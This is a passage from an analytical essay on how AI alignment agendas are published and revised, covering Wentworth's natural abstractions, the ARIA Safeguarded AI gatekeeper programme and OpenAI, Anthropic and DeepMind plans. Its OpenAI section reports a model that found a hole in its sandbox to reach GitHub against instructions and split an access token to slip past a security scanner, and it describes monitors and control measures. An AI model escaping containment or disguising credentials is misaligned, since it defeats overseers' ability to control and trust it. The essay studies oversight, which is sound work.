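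Jenner, Lang and Chan had tried to cover the whole agenda, but Soares took individual claims and pressed until he had an example small enough to check. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents because markets sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. In Soares's example, an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. It then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each $2 better off. Soares pointed out that sufficiently capable traders would take both deals and even things out between themselves. He had failed to get this across in general terms, but Wentworth seemed to change his mind when he heard the example.

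Soares had less success with natural abstractions. As he understood it, the concept of a window might consist of whatever you could work out about one window from all the others. He tried to find a counterexample to the theorem behind this idea and learned that it applied only to infinitely many variables. "There are only finitely many windows!" he objected. He looked for a finite version, couldn't find one, and gave up.

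He also examined the theorem that Lang had formalised. It shows that if a small summary of a large system exists, most of the system follows a fairly simple kind of probability distribution. But the theorem assumes that small summaries exist, and Soares wanted to know why they do. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and that he hadn't been paying enough attention to it.

Soares wondered whether he was being unfair. Perhaps Wentworth meant only that he had some beliefs and some suggestive mathematics, without claiming that the mathematics should persuade anybody. Wentworth saw this charitable reading in a draft and rejected it. Yet a commenter who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two had always understood the mathematics to be at an early stage and did not feel misled, but admitted that someone who knew only the posts might have a different impression. Wentworth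 said that his talks with Soares took place when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, so Soares was partly reviewing opinions that Wentworth had since revised.

### The critique becomes the introduction

Some readers now use the 2023 critique to learn or teach the agenda. One keeps returning to it to explain the hypothesis, and was happy to finally find a single post that made Wentworth's work understandable.

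The critics wanted to give newcomers an accurate picture, but one of them later had mixed feelings about the result. This critic was proud of the list of claims and thought Wentworth mostly agreed with it, but regretted not making the central disagreement plainer. Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the critic's own view. When the critics started writing, many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions, and some had too rosy a picture of the progress. People discussed the subject much less afterwards, so the critic doubted that the post had much impact.

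New readers of the critique learn the agenda in its critics' terms and as it stood in March 2023. Later critics have also started from other people's summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural*, from November 2024, opens with a summary, evidently written by someone else, of what John Wentworth proposed.

### Five editions of "The Plan"

The closest Wentworth has come to a canonical statement is "The Plan", a series of posts that began in 2021, with a new edition late each year.

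In the first edition, he hoped to have efficient algorithms soon for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds. A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that this "basically didn't happen". An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, had failed, though a different experiment on an image network had worked quite well. He also no longer wanted to "just aim for ambitious value learning", in which an AI learns what people value. Instead, he wanted to find out by experiment which targets an AI's own concepts could express, which might include corrigibility as well as human values. He was encouraged that he, Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem.

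In the 2023 edition he explained the plan again from the beginning, so readers didn't need the earlier ones. He also quoted Soares's account of the gas example from the largely unfavourable review to support the idea that humans and AI systems might share concepts.

Wentworth was more pessimistic in the 2024 edition. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon unite around a shared approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and his collaborator David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory, and he called the project "a pretty major mistake". But he thought their work on natural latents had basically solved the theory's problem with approximation, which both sets of critics had raised.

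A natural latent is a summary that meets two conditions, redundancy and independence. The energy of a gas meets the first because you can estimate it from any small region. It meets the second if, once you know the energy, observing one region gives you no further information about another. The energy then accounts for everything the regions have in common. These conditions correspond to the two separate definitions that the critics had described in 2023.

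In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) says that the plan has changed little and refers readers to the 2023 edition for the full version. He describes the Telephone theorem more carefully than before. He writes that information must be "approximately conserved" if it travels a nontrivial distance, and he doesn't mention low dimension. The theory still explains much less about how minds represent information than about which information they need. He agreed in March 2023 that this was one of the gaps, and he now lists it among the next bottlenecks.

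He and Lorell are looking for the next step in the physical world, where they want to know which properties of a system make certain summaries uniquely useful, and in trained networks, where they want to learn how patterns in the data end up inside the network. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work on the agenda full time, and lists a paper by Wentworth and Lorell on natural latents that stay the same across different ways of describing the world.

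Readers of the 2025 update raised objections that might remain even with a better theorem. One thought that love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might have no natural concept of them even if it shared our concept of energy. The same reader thought natural latents lumped together different things, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree.

Another reader doubted that anyone could retarget the search, because values are probably spread messily throughout a mind. Somebody replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning is fairly separate from values. The reader accepted this for short tasks but not for long ones. If an edit made a person work on one mathematical problem for 50 years, they would eventually ask why they were doing it, and it is hard to remove that question without also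 removing the curiosity they need to solve the problem.

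## Safeguarded AI: a forum proposal that became a numbered programme document

Wentworth publishes "The Plan" as yearly blog posts and can change it without announcing the change anywhere else. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, also first set out his agenda in a forum post. By 2024 it had become a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which now backs it with £59 million. ARIA publishes the agenda as a numbered "programme thesis" that opens with a note on what has changed, so in principle critics could name the version they were criticising and readers could check it.

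### From a forum draft to a government programme

Dalrymple posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in 2022. He called it an early draft, promised only that it was "probably worth the reader's time", and invited people who wanted to understand it better to message him. "Open agency", a phrase from the researcher Eric Drexler, describes many people and specialised AI systems working together in steps that others can inspect, more like an international organisation than a single agent. In Dalrymple's proposal, they would build a model of the world, use it to find strategies, and train a separate AI system to carry out each part of a strategy within a time limit.

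A few months later Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, wrote that the plan took extensive knowledge to understand and that the public explanations of it were insufficient. They based their much longer account on discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it. In the comments, someone who had spent more than 20 hours with Dalrymple over two months reported that he had "cached answers" to a surprising number of detailed technical questions. So a good deal of the agenda was still unwritten.

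In March 2024, after ARIA had published the thesis, Dalrymple added a note to the top of his 2022 post. He wrote that the post was now "largely outdated" and that he no longer used "OAA" as the name of his plan, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. A note like this would have saved Ben the time he spent on Ada's abandoned thesis. Other people were slower to update their pages. In September 2025 the forum's wiki entry, *Open Agency Architecture*, still recommended the February 2024 thesis as the "most up-to-date" explanation, although Dalrymple had revised it twice since then.

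Dalrymple also published "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with many co-authors in May 2024. The paper gives a general framework for proposals like his, and he used its categories in the next version of the thesis. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director in 2026 and wrote version 2.0, *Safeguarded AI*.

| Statement | Date | Author | Length | Intended readers |
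|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency architecture post | 2022 | Dalrymple | A short draft | Forum readers willing to ask him questions |
| "Bold Plan" explanation | 2023 | Kolly and Segerie | Long | Forum readers, with a simple overview before the technical parts |
| Thesis v1.0 and v1.1 | February 2024 and later that year | Dalrymple | 19 pages (v1.1) | Possible applicants, and experts whose criticism ARIA wanted |
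| "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" | May 2024 | Dalrymple and co-authors | A research paper | Other researchers |
| Thesis v1.2 | August 2024 | Dalrymple | Slightly longer than v1.1 | As for v1.1 |
| Thesis v2.0 | May 2026 | Ammann | About half as long as v1.2 | Applicants, possible users and anyone with feedback |

### How the guarantee would work

Developers often test an AI model by giving it a list of questions and counting the unsafe answers. In version 1.1 of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that any such list is finite, so a clean result reveals little about the questions nobody asked. He wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

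for every C in I, P(something unsafe happens, starting from C) ≤ p

The guarantee needs three things. A world model describes mathematically where the AI system will operate and how that environment changes. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely they are allowed to be. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple called the combination a "gatekeeper", because it would let an AI system act only within limits people had agreed on.

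Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model covers power stations, cables, weather and demand. Dalrymple's example of a specification imagines running the model twice for each way the unknowns could turn out, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Out of a million equally likely winters, fewer than 100 could contain such a person.

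Because the specification is precise, a critic can find fault with it immediately. A winter in which the AI injures one person counts the same as a winter in which it injures thousands. If the grid would collapse without a controller, "doing nothing" would harm many people, so the AI could harm those same people without breaking the rule.

The next step is to prove that the AI meets the specification. A second AI system searches for the proof and produces a certificate that a very simple program can check. Similarly, the prime factors of a huge number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. People therefore have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI that found the proof. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the world model.

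Proving in advance that a controller is safe in every situation might take too much computing. Dalrymple's alternative was to check each action just before the AI takes it. The verifier has to confirm that, after the action, a simpler backup controller could very likely still bring the grid back to a safe state. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The previous check has already shown that the backup can probably recover from the current state.

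### What changed in version 1.2

Dalrymple listed several changes at the front of version 1.2 of *Safeguarded AI*. He reorganised the machine-learning work, moved the work on how the public would help set specifications to another part of the programme, and added a section on international cooperation.

His most important change was to accept weaker guarantees. In version 1.1, the AI had to find a proof that the probability of breaking the specification was below a certain limit. In version 1.2, Dalrymple used three of the verification levels from "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI":

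- V9 is the old standard, an upper limit on the risk that is certain to hold if the world model is right, usually with a proof certificate.
- V8 is an estimate of the risk, with a mathematical limit on how far off it can be after a practical amount of computing.
- V7 is an estimate that is sure to become correct only as the computing time grows without limit, combined with a search for the worst case.

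Suppose the true risk in the model is one in a thousand. A V9 method could never certify a limit of one in a hundred thousand, but a V7 method might report that figure if someone stopped it too soon. Dalrymple acknowledged in his note that these were "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees". An objection that proofs are impossible for large neural networks would therefore seriously damage version 1.1 but leave version 1.2 with two other routes.

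The note omits other changes. The subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". Dalrymple had written that the programme would channel AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", and now wrote only "responsibly". He also added that specifications should focus, for the duration of the programme, on harm "caused from within the system itself". The last change could matter to a critic because it gives less attention to harm that starts outside the system, such as an attack on the grid.

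Some of these changes may be ordinary editing, and the first two fit the weaker guarantees he announced. But a critic could find them only by comparing the two texts line by line, which is hard when the labels are wrong. Dalrymple's accessible edition of version 1.2 has "v1.1" on its front page, and still did in August 2025. The file containing the real version 1.1 has only "V1" in its name. So two documents labelled "v1.1" differ on what counts as a guarantee, and a critic who cites "v1.1" might mean either.

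### Dickson's objections

Version 1.2 came out in August 2024, the same month as a widely applicable criticism of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that such proofs work on systems with fully specified rules, and that the real world is rarely like that.

Dickson's first point was that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dalrymple wasn't relying on one, because he wanted to model only the parts of the world relevant to a task. His early applications had to be in areas that scientists already understood well, where the main difficulty was "just a lot of moving parts". Balancing a grid might qualify, so the objection mostly doesn't apply there. It is stronger against some of his other candidates, such as modelling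 infectious diseases, and strongest against his larger ambition of protecting humanity from "rogue AIs", which could act in ways that no model of a grid would include.

Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect accurate enough data about initial conditions to derive strong guarantees. Dalrymple had partly anticipated this objection. He required the proof to hold for a whole family of initial conditions, so nobody needed to measure the true ones exactly. He also ruled out early applications that were too sensitive to small differences or too hard to measure.

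But someone still has to choose the family. A family wide enough to be sure of including the real grid may also include conditions in which the controller fails, in which case the guarantee can't be proved. A narrower family may allow a valid proof but leave out the real grid. Dalrymple planned to monitor whether incoming data still fitted the model, which could warn operators that the guarantee no longer applied but couldn't restore it.

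Dickson's third complaint was that engineers had known about these limitations for decades and that leading advocates of verification had mostly dismissed them. This is unfair to the thesis. Dalrymple wrote that most people considered such guarantees impossible or impractical, and he designed each of the programme's three technical areas to challenge one form of that doubt. The doubts were that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system couldn't compete economically, and that nobody would use one even if it could compete.

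Dickson and Dalrymple were therefore discussing the same proposal on only some points, partly because Dickson was criticising a group of advocates with related plans. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had written a paper called "Provably safe systems". In the comments on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, the forum post that announced the thesis, Dalrymple said that he was in that paper's acknowledgements and that he and Tegmark had met to discuss the similarities.

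In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter who was evidently Omohundro defended "Max and my approach". He responded to the common argument that verification is hopeless because no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. He said designers only need to make their own systems verifiable, not verify every possible program. That is a good answer to an objection about software, but not to Dickson's objections about the physical world. Another commenter strongly supported programs that carry proofs about themselves, but still found the proposals Dickson was attacking "wildly unrealistic".

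A version number couldn't have prevented this confusion, because it only identifies which edition of Dalrymple's thesis a critic means. Readers of Dickson's critique also needed to know which of his objections applied to the thesis and which to other people's plans.

Another complaint was about evidence. Kolly and Segerie's explanation had mentioned a possible demonstration in Super Mario, using a mathematics of uncertainty that allows for ranges of probabilities. About two years later, a reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* found it "very regrettable" that nobody had built one. The reviewer argued that if the demonstration was easy, someone should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people would have learned from trying. The complete lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending more agendas of this kind to policymakers.

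### The programme changes before the thesis does

ARIA's second technical area was meant to produce AI systems that build world models, find proofs and learn to control things in a verifiable way. ARIA (2025) invited proposals for it that April. Up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing full bids, and one non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million.

ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon do much of what the winning team was supposed to develop. He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the bids, but said it hadn't occurred to him that they could cancel the award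 until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA decided to put more resources into the mathematical tools, which any AI model could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

In 2026 ARIA also changed the third technical area, dropping a planned round of funding for physical applications and making cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it did this because rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dalrymple had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chat service. A gatekeeper makes less difference once people can get the same capabilities elsewhere. This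 hypothesis was not among the three doubts that the thesis was meant to challenge.

ARIA (2026) reported at the end of April that Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser, and the new thesis followed in May. For about six months, then, the latest version of the thesis described a major project that ARIA had cancelled. ARIA had announced the cancellation publicly, but a critic who relied on the thesis would have been criticising an abandoned plan.

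The cancellation also removed a difficulty for outside critics. Dalrymple had wanted the machine-learning work to be done in a secure environment, with strict confidentiality agreements covering even "most concrete algorithmic ideas", because the results could also help people misuse AI. Much of the evidence on whether provably safe systems could compete with ordinary ones would therefore have been confidential. The tools ARIA is now paying for are open source by default, but ARIA never chose a team to build the provably safe systems.

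### What version 2.0 changes

Ammann opens version 2.0 by explaining two of the changes. The £18 million went to tools because AI had progressed faster than expected, and the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient because an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She also links to the original thesis.

The second change removes most of Dalrymple's argument about how the programme would reduce the danger from advanced AI. He had pictured rival developers or governments deciding whether to use very powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. He estimated that people expected this safer route to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, which would make cooperation unattractive. If a successful programme convinced them that it would take 13 years and earn 6%, he thought cooperating could become rational.

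| Topic | Version 1.2 | Version 2.0 | Does Ammann point out the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | One organisation develops the AI systems for the gatekeeper | Cancelled | Yes, with the reason |
| Applications | Physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later | Yes |
| Route to safety | Global agreement to use gatekeepers | Verified software and infrastructure that make society more resilient | Yes |
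| Extinction and "rogue AIs" | Reasons for the programme | Absent | No |
| Measure of success | An AI system that outperforms existing operations and is more robust | "Credible proof points" on important systems, and the tools behind them | No |
| Scientific models | Models accurate enough to support guarantees | Verification may have to test consistency instead of correctness | No |

The new measure of success makes the programme harder to prove wrong. A critic could check whether an AI-run grid performed better than an existing one, but people may disagree about whether a proof point is credible.

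Ammann also renumbered the technical areas. "TA2" used to mean machine learning and now means applications, which were previously "TA3". She explains this in an appendix, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page marks the old calls accordingly. But a new reader who finds an old comment that TA2 should be secret could easily think it refers to the cybersecurity projects.

Dickson's objections are less of a problem for these projects. A firewall is software, so its rules can be fully specified, unlike biology, though a proof about it still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. ARIA has funded eight projects with £22 million, and its newer call for proposals requires a separate team to attack each verified system. But ARIA attributes its narrower focus to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and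 medical devices, so the change shouldn't be read as an admission that Dickson was right.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, another critic had already separated verified software from the more ambitious plans. The critic thought some of those plans needed something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The critic broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but did not think it could replace work on AI safety.

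That criticism would have been important in 2024, when Dalrymple wrote that success in all three technical areas would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Ammann does not repeat this claim. One question she leaves open is whether the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". This matters because the usefulness of AI in her programme, which began as a proposal for solving the alignment problem, now depends partly on other people's progress with alignment.

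## Company agendas: public statements and unpublished internal work

ARIA numbers the editions of its agenda and explains some of the changes at the front. The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly describe their alignment plans to outsiders in blog posts. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI published at least eight posts on how it planned to keep its systems safe, and readers have had to work out for themselves which of those plans still apply.

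### OpenAI's plan of 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out a three-part plan. The first part, already under way, was to train models on people's ratings of their answers. This would stop working once models did things that people couldn't judge, so the second part was to train models to help people judge. The third was to train models to do alignment research. The three researchers wanted a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans and help align its successors. They did not expect to find a solution that worked at every level of capability.

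The plan gave critics a lot to work with, because it was official and recent, and the researchers had written down the beliefs it rested on. One was that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Their best evidence was an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when they read the model's own critical comments on them. But anyone can check a summary against the original text, and nothing comparable exists for checking a claim about a future system's goals.

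The official plan listed five limitations. The most serious was that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. Leike, who co-wrote the plan, had raised a different concern on his own blog that March. He worried that because alignment research is mostly similar to other machine-learning work, AI might already be automating the research that makes AI more capable by the time it could contribute much to alignment. The five limitations don't include this concern, so a critic who read only the official plan would have missed it.

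That December, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* reported that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan but thought it very important that OpenAI had one and had said what it was. The post challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans, and readers to criticise OpenAI's. A commenter, evidently someone behind OpenAI's plan, welcomed more critiques of "our approach".

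The alignment researcher Alex Flint published his "Notes on OpenAI's alignment plan" the same month. OpenAI had only one plan, so it was clear which one he meant, and readers can still compare his notes with it. Critics of Christiano rarely had this advantage. But OpenAI announced a different plan seven months later, so anyone who wants to use an objection from 2022 against a later plan first has to check whether it still applies.

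### Superalignment

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a new team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check whether it was trustworthy, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

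The new plan grew out of the old one. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) described the three parts of the 2022 plan and reported Leike's remark that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. But Leike and Sutskever didn't mention the 2022 plan or say whether the new plan replaced it or added to it.

In 2022 OpenAI thought it could probably build a useful alignment assistant "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". In 2023 it said it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about an assistant and the second about superintelligence, but Leike might also have changed his mind. Critics who had argued in 2022 that OpenAI needed new ideas therefore couldn't tell whether it had come to agree with them. The answer is easier to guess for robustness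 and interpretability, because OpenAI had admitted in 2022 that it was underinvesting in them and the 2023 plan included both.

Leike and Sutskever committed to a definition of success that included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved. OpenAI could hardly do that in private. The two also planned to share more of their roadmap later.

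OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to this. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the last case, the team could have received almost nothing until mid-2026 without OpenAI breaking its promise. Outsiders couldn't have learned about this ambiguity from the announcement, where the figure looks precise.

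OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike left for Anthropic, and Sutskever left and founded Safe Superintelligence, so the people best able to explain the 2023 plan were now working for OpenAI's competitors.

### A "current snapshot"

OpenAI published its next general statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, in 2025. The company called it "a current snapshot" of its principles and explained one large change in its thinking. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise for the moment. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it. The statement did not mention Superalignment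 or the 2022 plan.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the alignment research? | AI systems, with people reviewing their work | An automated alignment researcher | Not stated, though future AI "might contribute" to safety measures |
| Does OpenAI need new ideas? | Probably not, to build a useful assistant | Yes, to control superintelligence | It believes more intelligent models can help align superintelligence, but this is "not yet proven" |
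| Deadline | None | Four years | None |
| Interpretability | An admitted weakness | Part of the checks on the automated researcher | Not mentioned |

The gaps in the last column don't show whether OpenAI had given up the automated researcher or just had no reason to mention it in a post about principles. It had not given up automation. In a livestream that October, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its internal target for an AI researcher, and a forum user transcribed the relevant passages for others. But this system would research AI in general, which Leike had worried about in March 2022.

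The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length to the 2025 statement in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He praised OpenAI for laying out its thinking clearly, then attacked several of its main assumptions. Like Flint, he could do this because he had a text to work from, but no one outside the company could tell from that text whether the four-year goal still stood.

### The posts of 2026

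Despite its title, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is mostly an account of how one model, which could work alone for very long periods, misbehaved inside the company. During one test it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's rules required entrants to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, found one, and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case a security scanner caught it using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token.

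OpenAI paused the model's use, trained it to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and the company judged what they missed to be minor.

Critics can learn a good deal from this about how OpenAI's models fail, but much less about what research OpenAI expects to prevent such failures in a far more capable model. OpenAI concluded that careful deployment reveals what tests miss, which fits the 2025 principles, but it didn't refer to any earlier plan.

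That summer OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began to write about safety much more often. On 18 August OpenAI said that many workloads involving Astra, its newest model, would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff would have 30 minutes to show that a security alert was a false alarm before the process was halted. In September Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his own view in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes him as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

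In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) reconstructed even a signed essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. The day after the essay was published, Mowshowitz restated its main points in a numbered list, "translated into my own voice". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI agrees with Pachocki's warning but accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. He thinks people may dismiss such warnings as self-interested hype unless OpenAI gives its concrete reasons for them.

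Three weeks after the essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wanted to apply the idea earlier, during training. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

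*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After a team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the first team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

Such a document could be more useful to a critic than a research plan, because its authors have to say why they think a particular run is safe and respond to somebody who disagrees. But under the guidelines as 卜 describes them, the cases go to internal oversight bodies and auditors, and OpenAI commits to telling the public only what it learned from investigating serious incidents.

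On 18 November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". Seven weeks earlier, it had called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. Outsiders would need to see a finished case to know how far OpenAI had moved from aspiration to practice.

The Superalignment plan replaced the 2022 plan, and the 2025 principles replaced Superalignment, but OpenAI announced neither replacement. Its 2026 posts deal mainly with running and containing models, so the research claims of 2022 and 2023 have no clear successor. OpenAI's 2022 hope of handing AI systems "almost all of the cognitive labor" of alignment research is also now in tension with another of its statements from September 2026, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. There OpenAI said that nobody should pursue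 fully autonomous self-improvement by AI until it can be done safely, and that people might struggle to supervise AI that did more of the research. The two positions could be compatible if people stayed closely involved, but OpenAI would have to explain how much of the work people would keep.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's fullest account of its thinking is "Core Views on AI Safety", from March 2023. It describes three possibilities: alignment might be fairly easy, hard but solvable with a great deal of work, or practically impossible. Anthropic didn't know which was true, so it planned to spread its research over several approaches, including interpretability and ways of supervising systems that people can't easily judge. If the evidence suggested that alignment was practically impossible, its job would be to show that safety methods were failing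 and raise the alarm.

This is honest about uncertainty, but it is hard to argue against. A critic who proves that one approach can't work has only removed one item from a portfolio, and a critic who thinks alignment is practically impossible is raising a possibility Anthropic has already allowed for. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three possibilities and no precise test for telling them apart. In January 2025 its alignment researchers published a list of technical problems they wanted other people to work on. The list shows much of what they considered unsolved, but it isn't a plan for the company. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also had a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is probably the nearest thing to a successor to "Core Views". The roadmap belongs to a policy on managing risk, and readers still have to go to "Core Views" for the reasoning about how hard alignment is.

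Google DeepMind published "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" in April 2025. At about 145 pages, it is much longer than anything comparable from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its first author is Rohin Shah, who had questioned whether MIRI's theories could ever affect real systems, and its other authors include Alex Turner, who worked on shard theory. The paper focuses on two dangers, people misusing AI and AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes. For the second, it proposes that developers first try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people supervise it, and then surround the model with monitoring and restrictions that should limit the damage if the training failed.

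Shah and his colleagues also state their assumptions, one of which is that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can test a method on today's systems and adjust it before much stronger ones arrive. This is close to what Soares had asked for in the case of shard theory, a list of the conditions on which a plan depends. A critic who expects a sudden jump knows which assumption to dispute, and a reader can see how much of the approach would fail if that assumption were wrong. The paper describes research that they think is worth doing, but it doesn't cover how many people or computers DeepMind has assigned to each part, or what the company would do if a part failed.

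Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has not published a technical agenda. Sutskever and two co-founders launched the company in June 2024 with a short web page. They wrote that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that it would advance safety and capabilities together.

The most detailed account of Sutskever's thinking since then is an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He talked about building AI that cares about sentient life, and said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. When Patel asked how a machine might learn as reliably as a person does, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that this was one of the ideas people in the field could no longer discuss freely. So at least part of the agenda is withheld, and a critic can object to the company's goal or its secrecy but has no method to criticise.

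### A policy with version numbers

Anthropic has been much more systematic about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy ties safety measures to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic numbers each edition and keeps the old ones available.

In the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and the newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic could reasonably argue that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. The earlier edition is public, so anyone can check that the company made the pledge.

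OpenAI's old posts are also still online, so access to old text alone doesn't explain the difference. If a promise disappears between two editions of the same document, the authors have removed it. But OpenAI might have left the four-year goal out of a post on its general principles just because it was writing about something else.

When OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, it explained that its existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing severe risks and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to legal requirements. OpenAI has never published a similar explanation for its alignment plans of 2022 and 2023.

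In policies of this kind, developers say when they will test a model, which results would worry them, and under what conditions they would halt development or deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares several of them. It would be a mistake to treat such a policy as a company's alignment agenda, because the company could keep every promise in it without having any idea how to align a very capable system. It would run its tests, see that the model was dangerous, and stop. In a research agenda, the company has to explain why some piece of work would let it go on safely.

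The objections differ as well. Showing that Anthropic's thresholds are too high doesn't show whether interpretability will work, and the thresholds might still be right even if interpretability fails completely.

### Grading what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts assigns the grades using about three dozen indicators, with evidence from public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, not including Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. In the existential safety category, which includes whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling systems smarter than people, no company got higher than a D.

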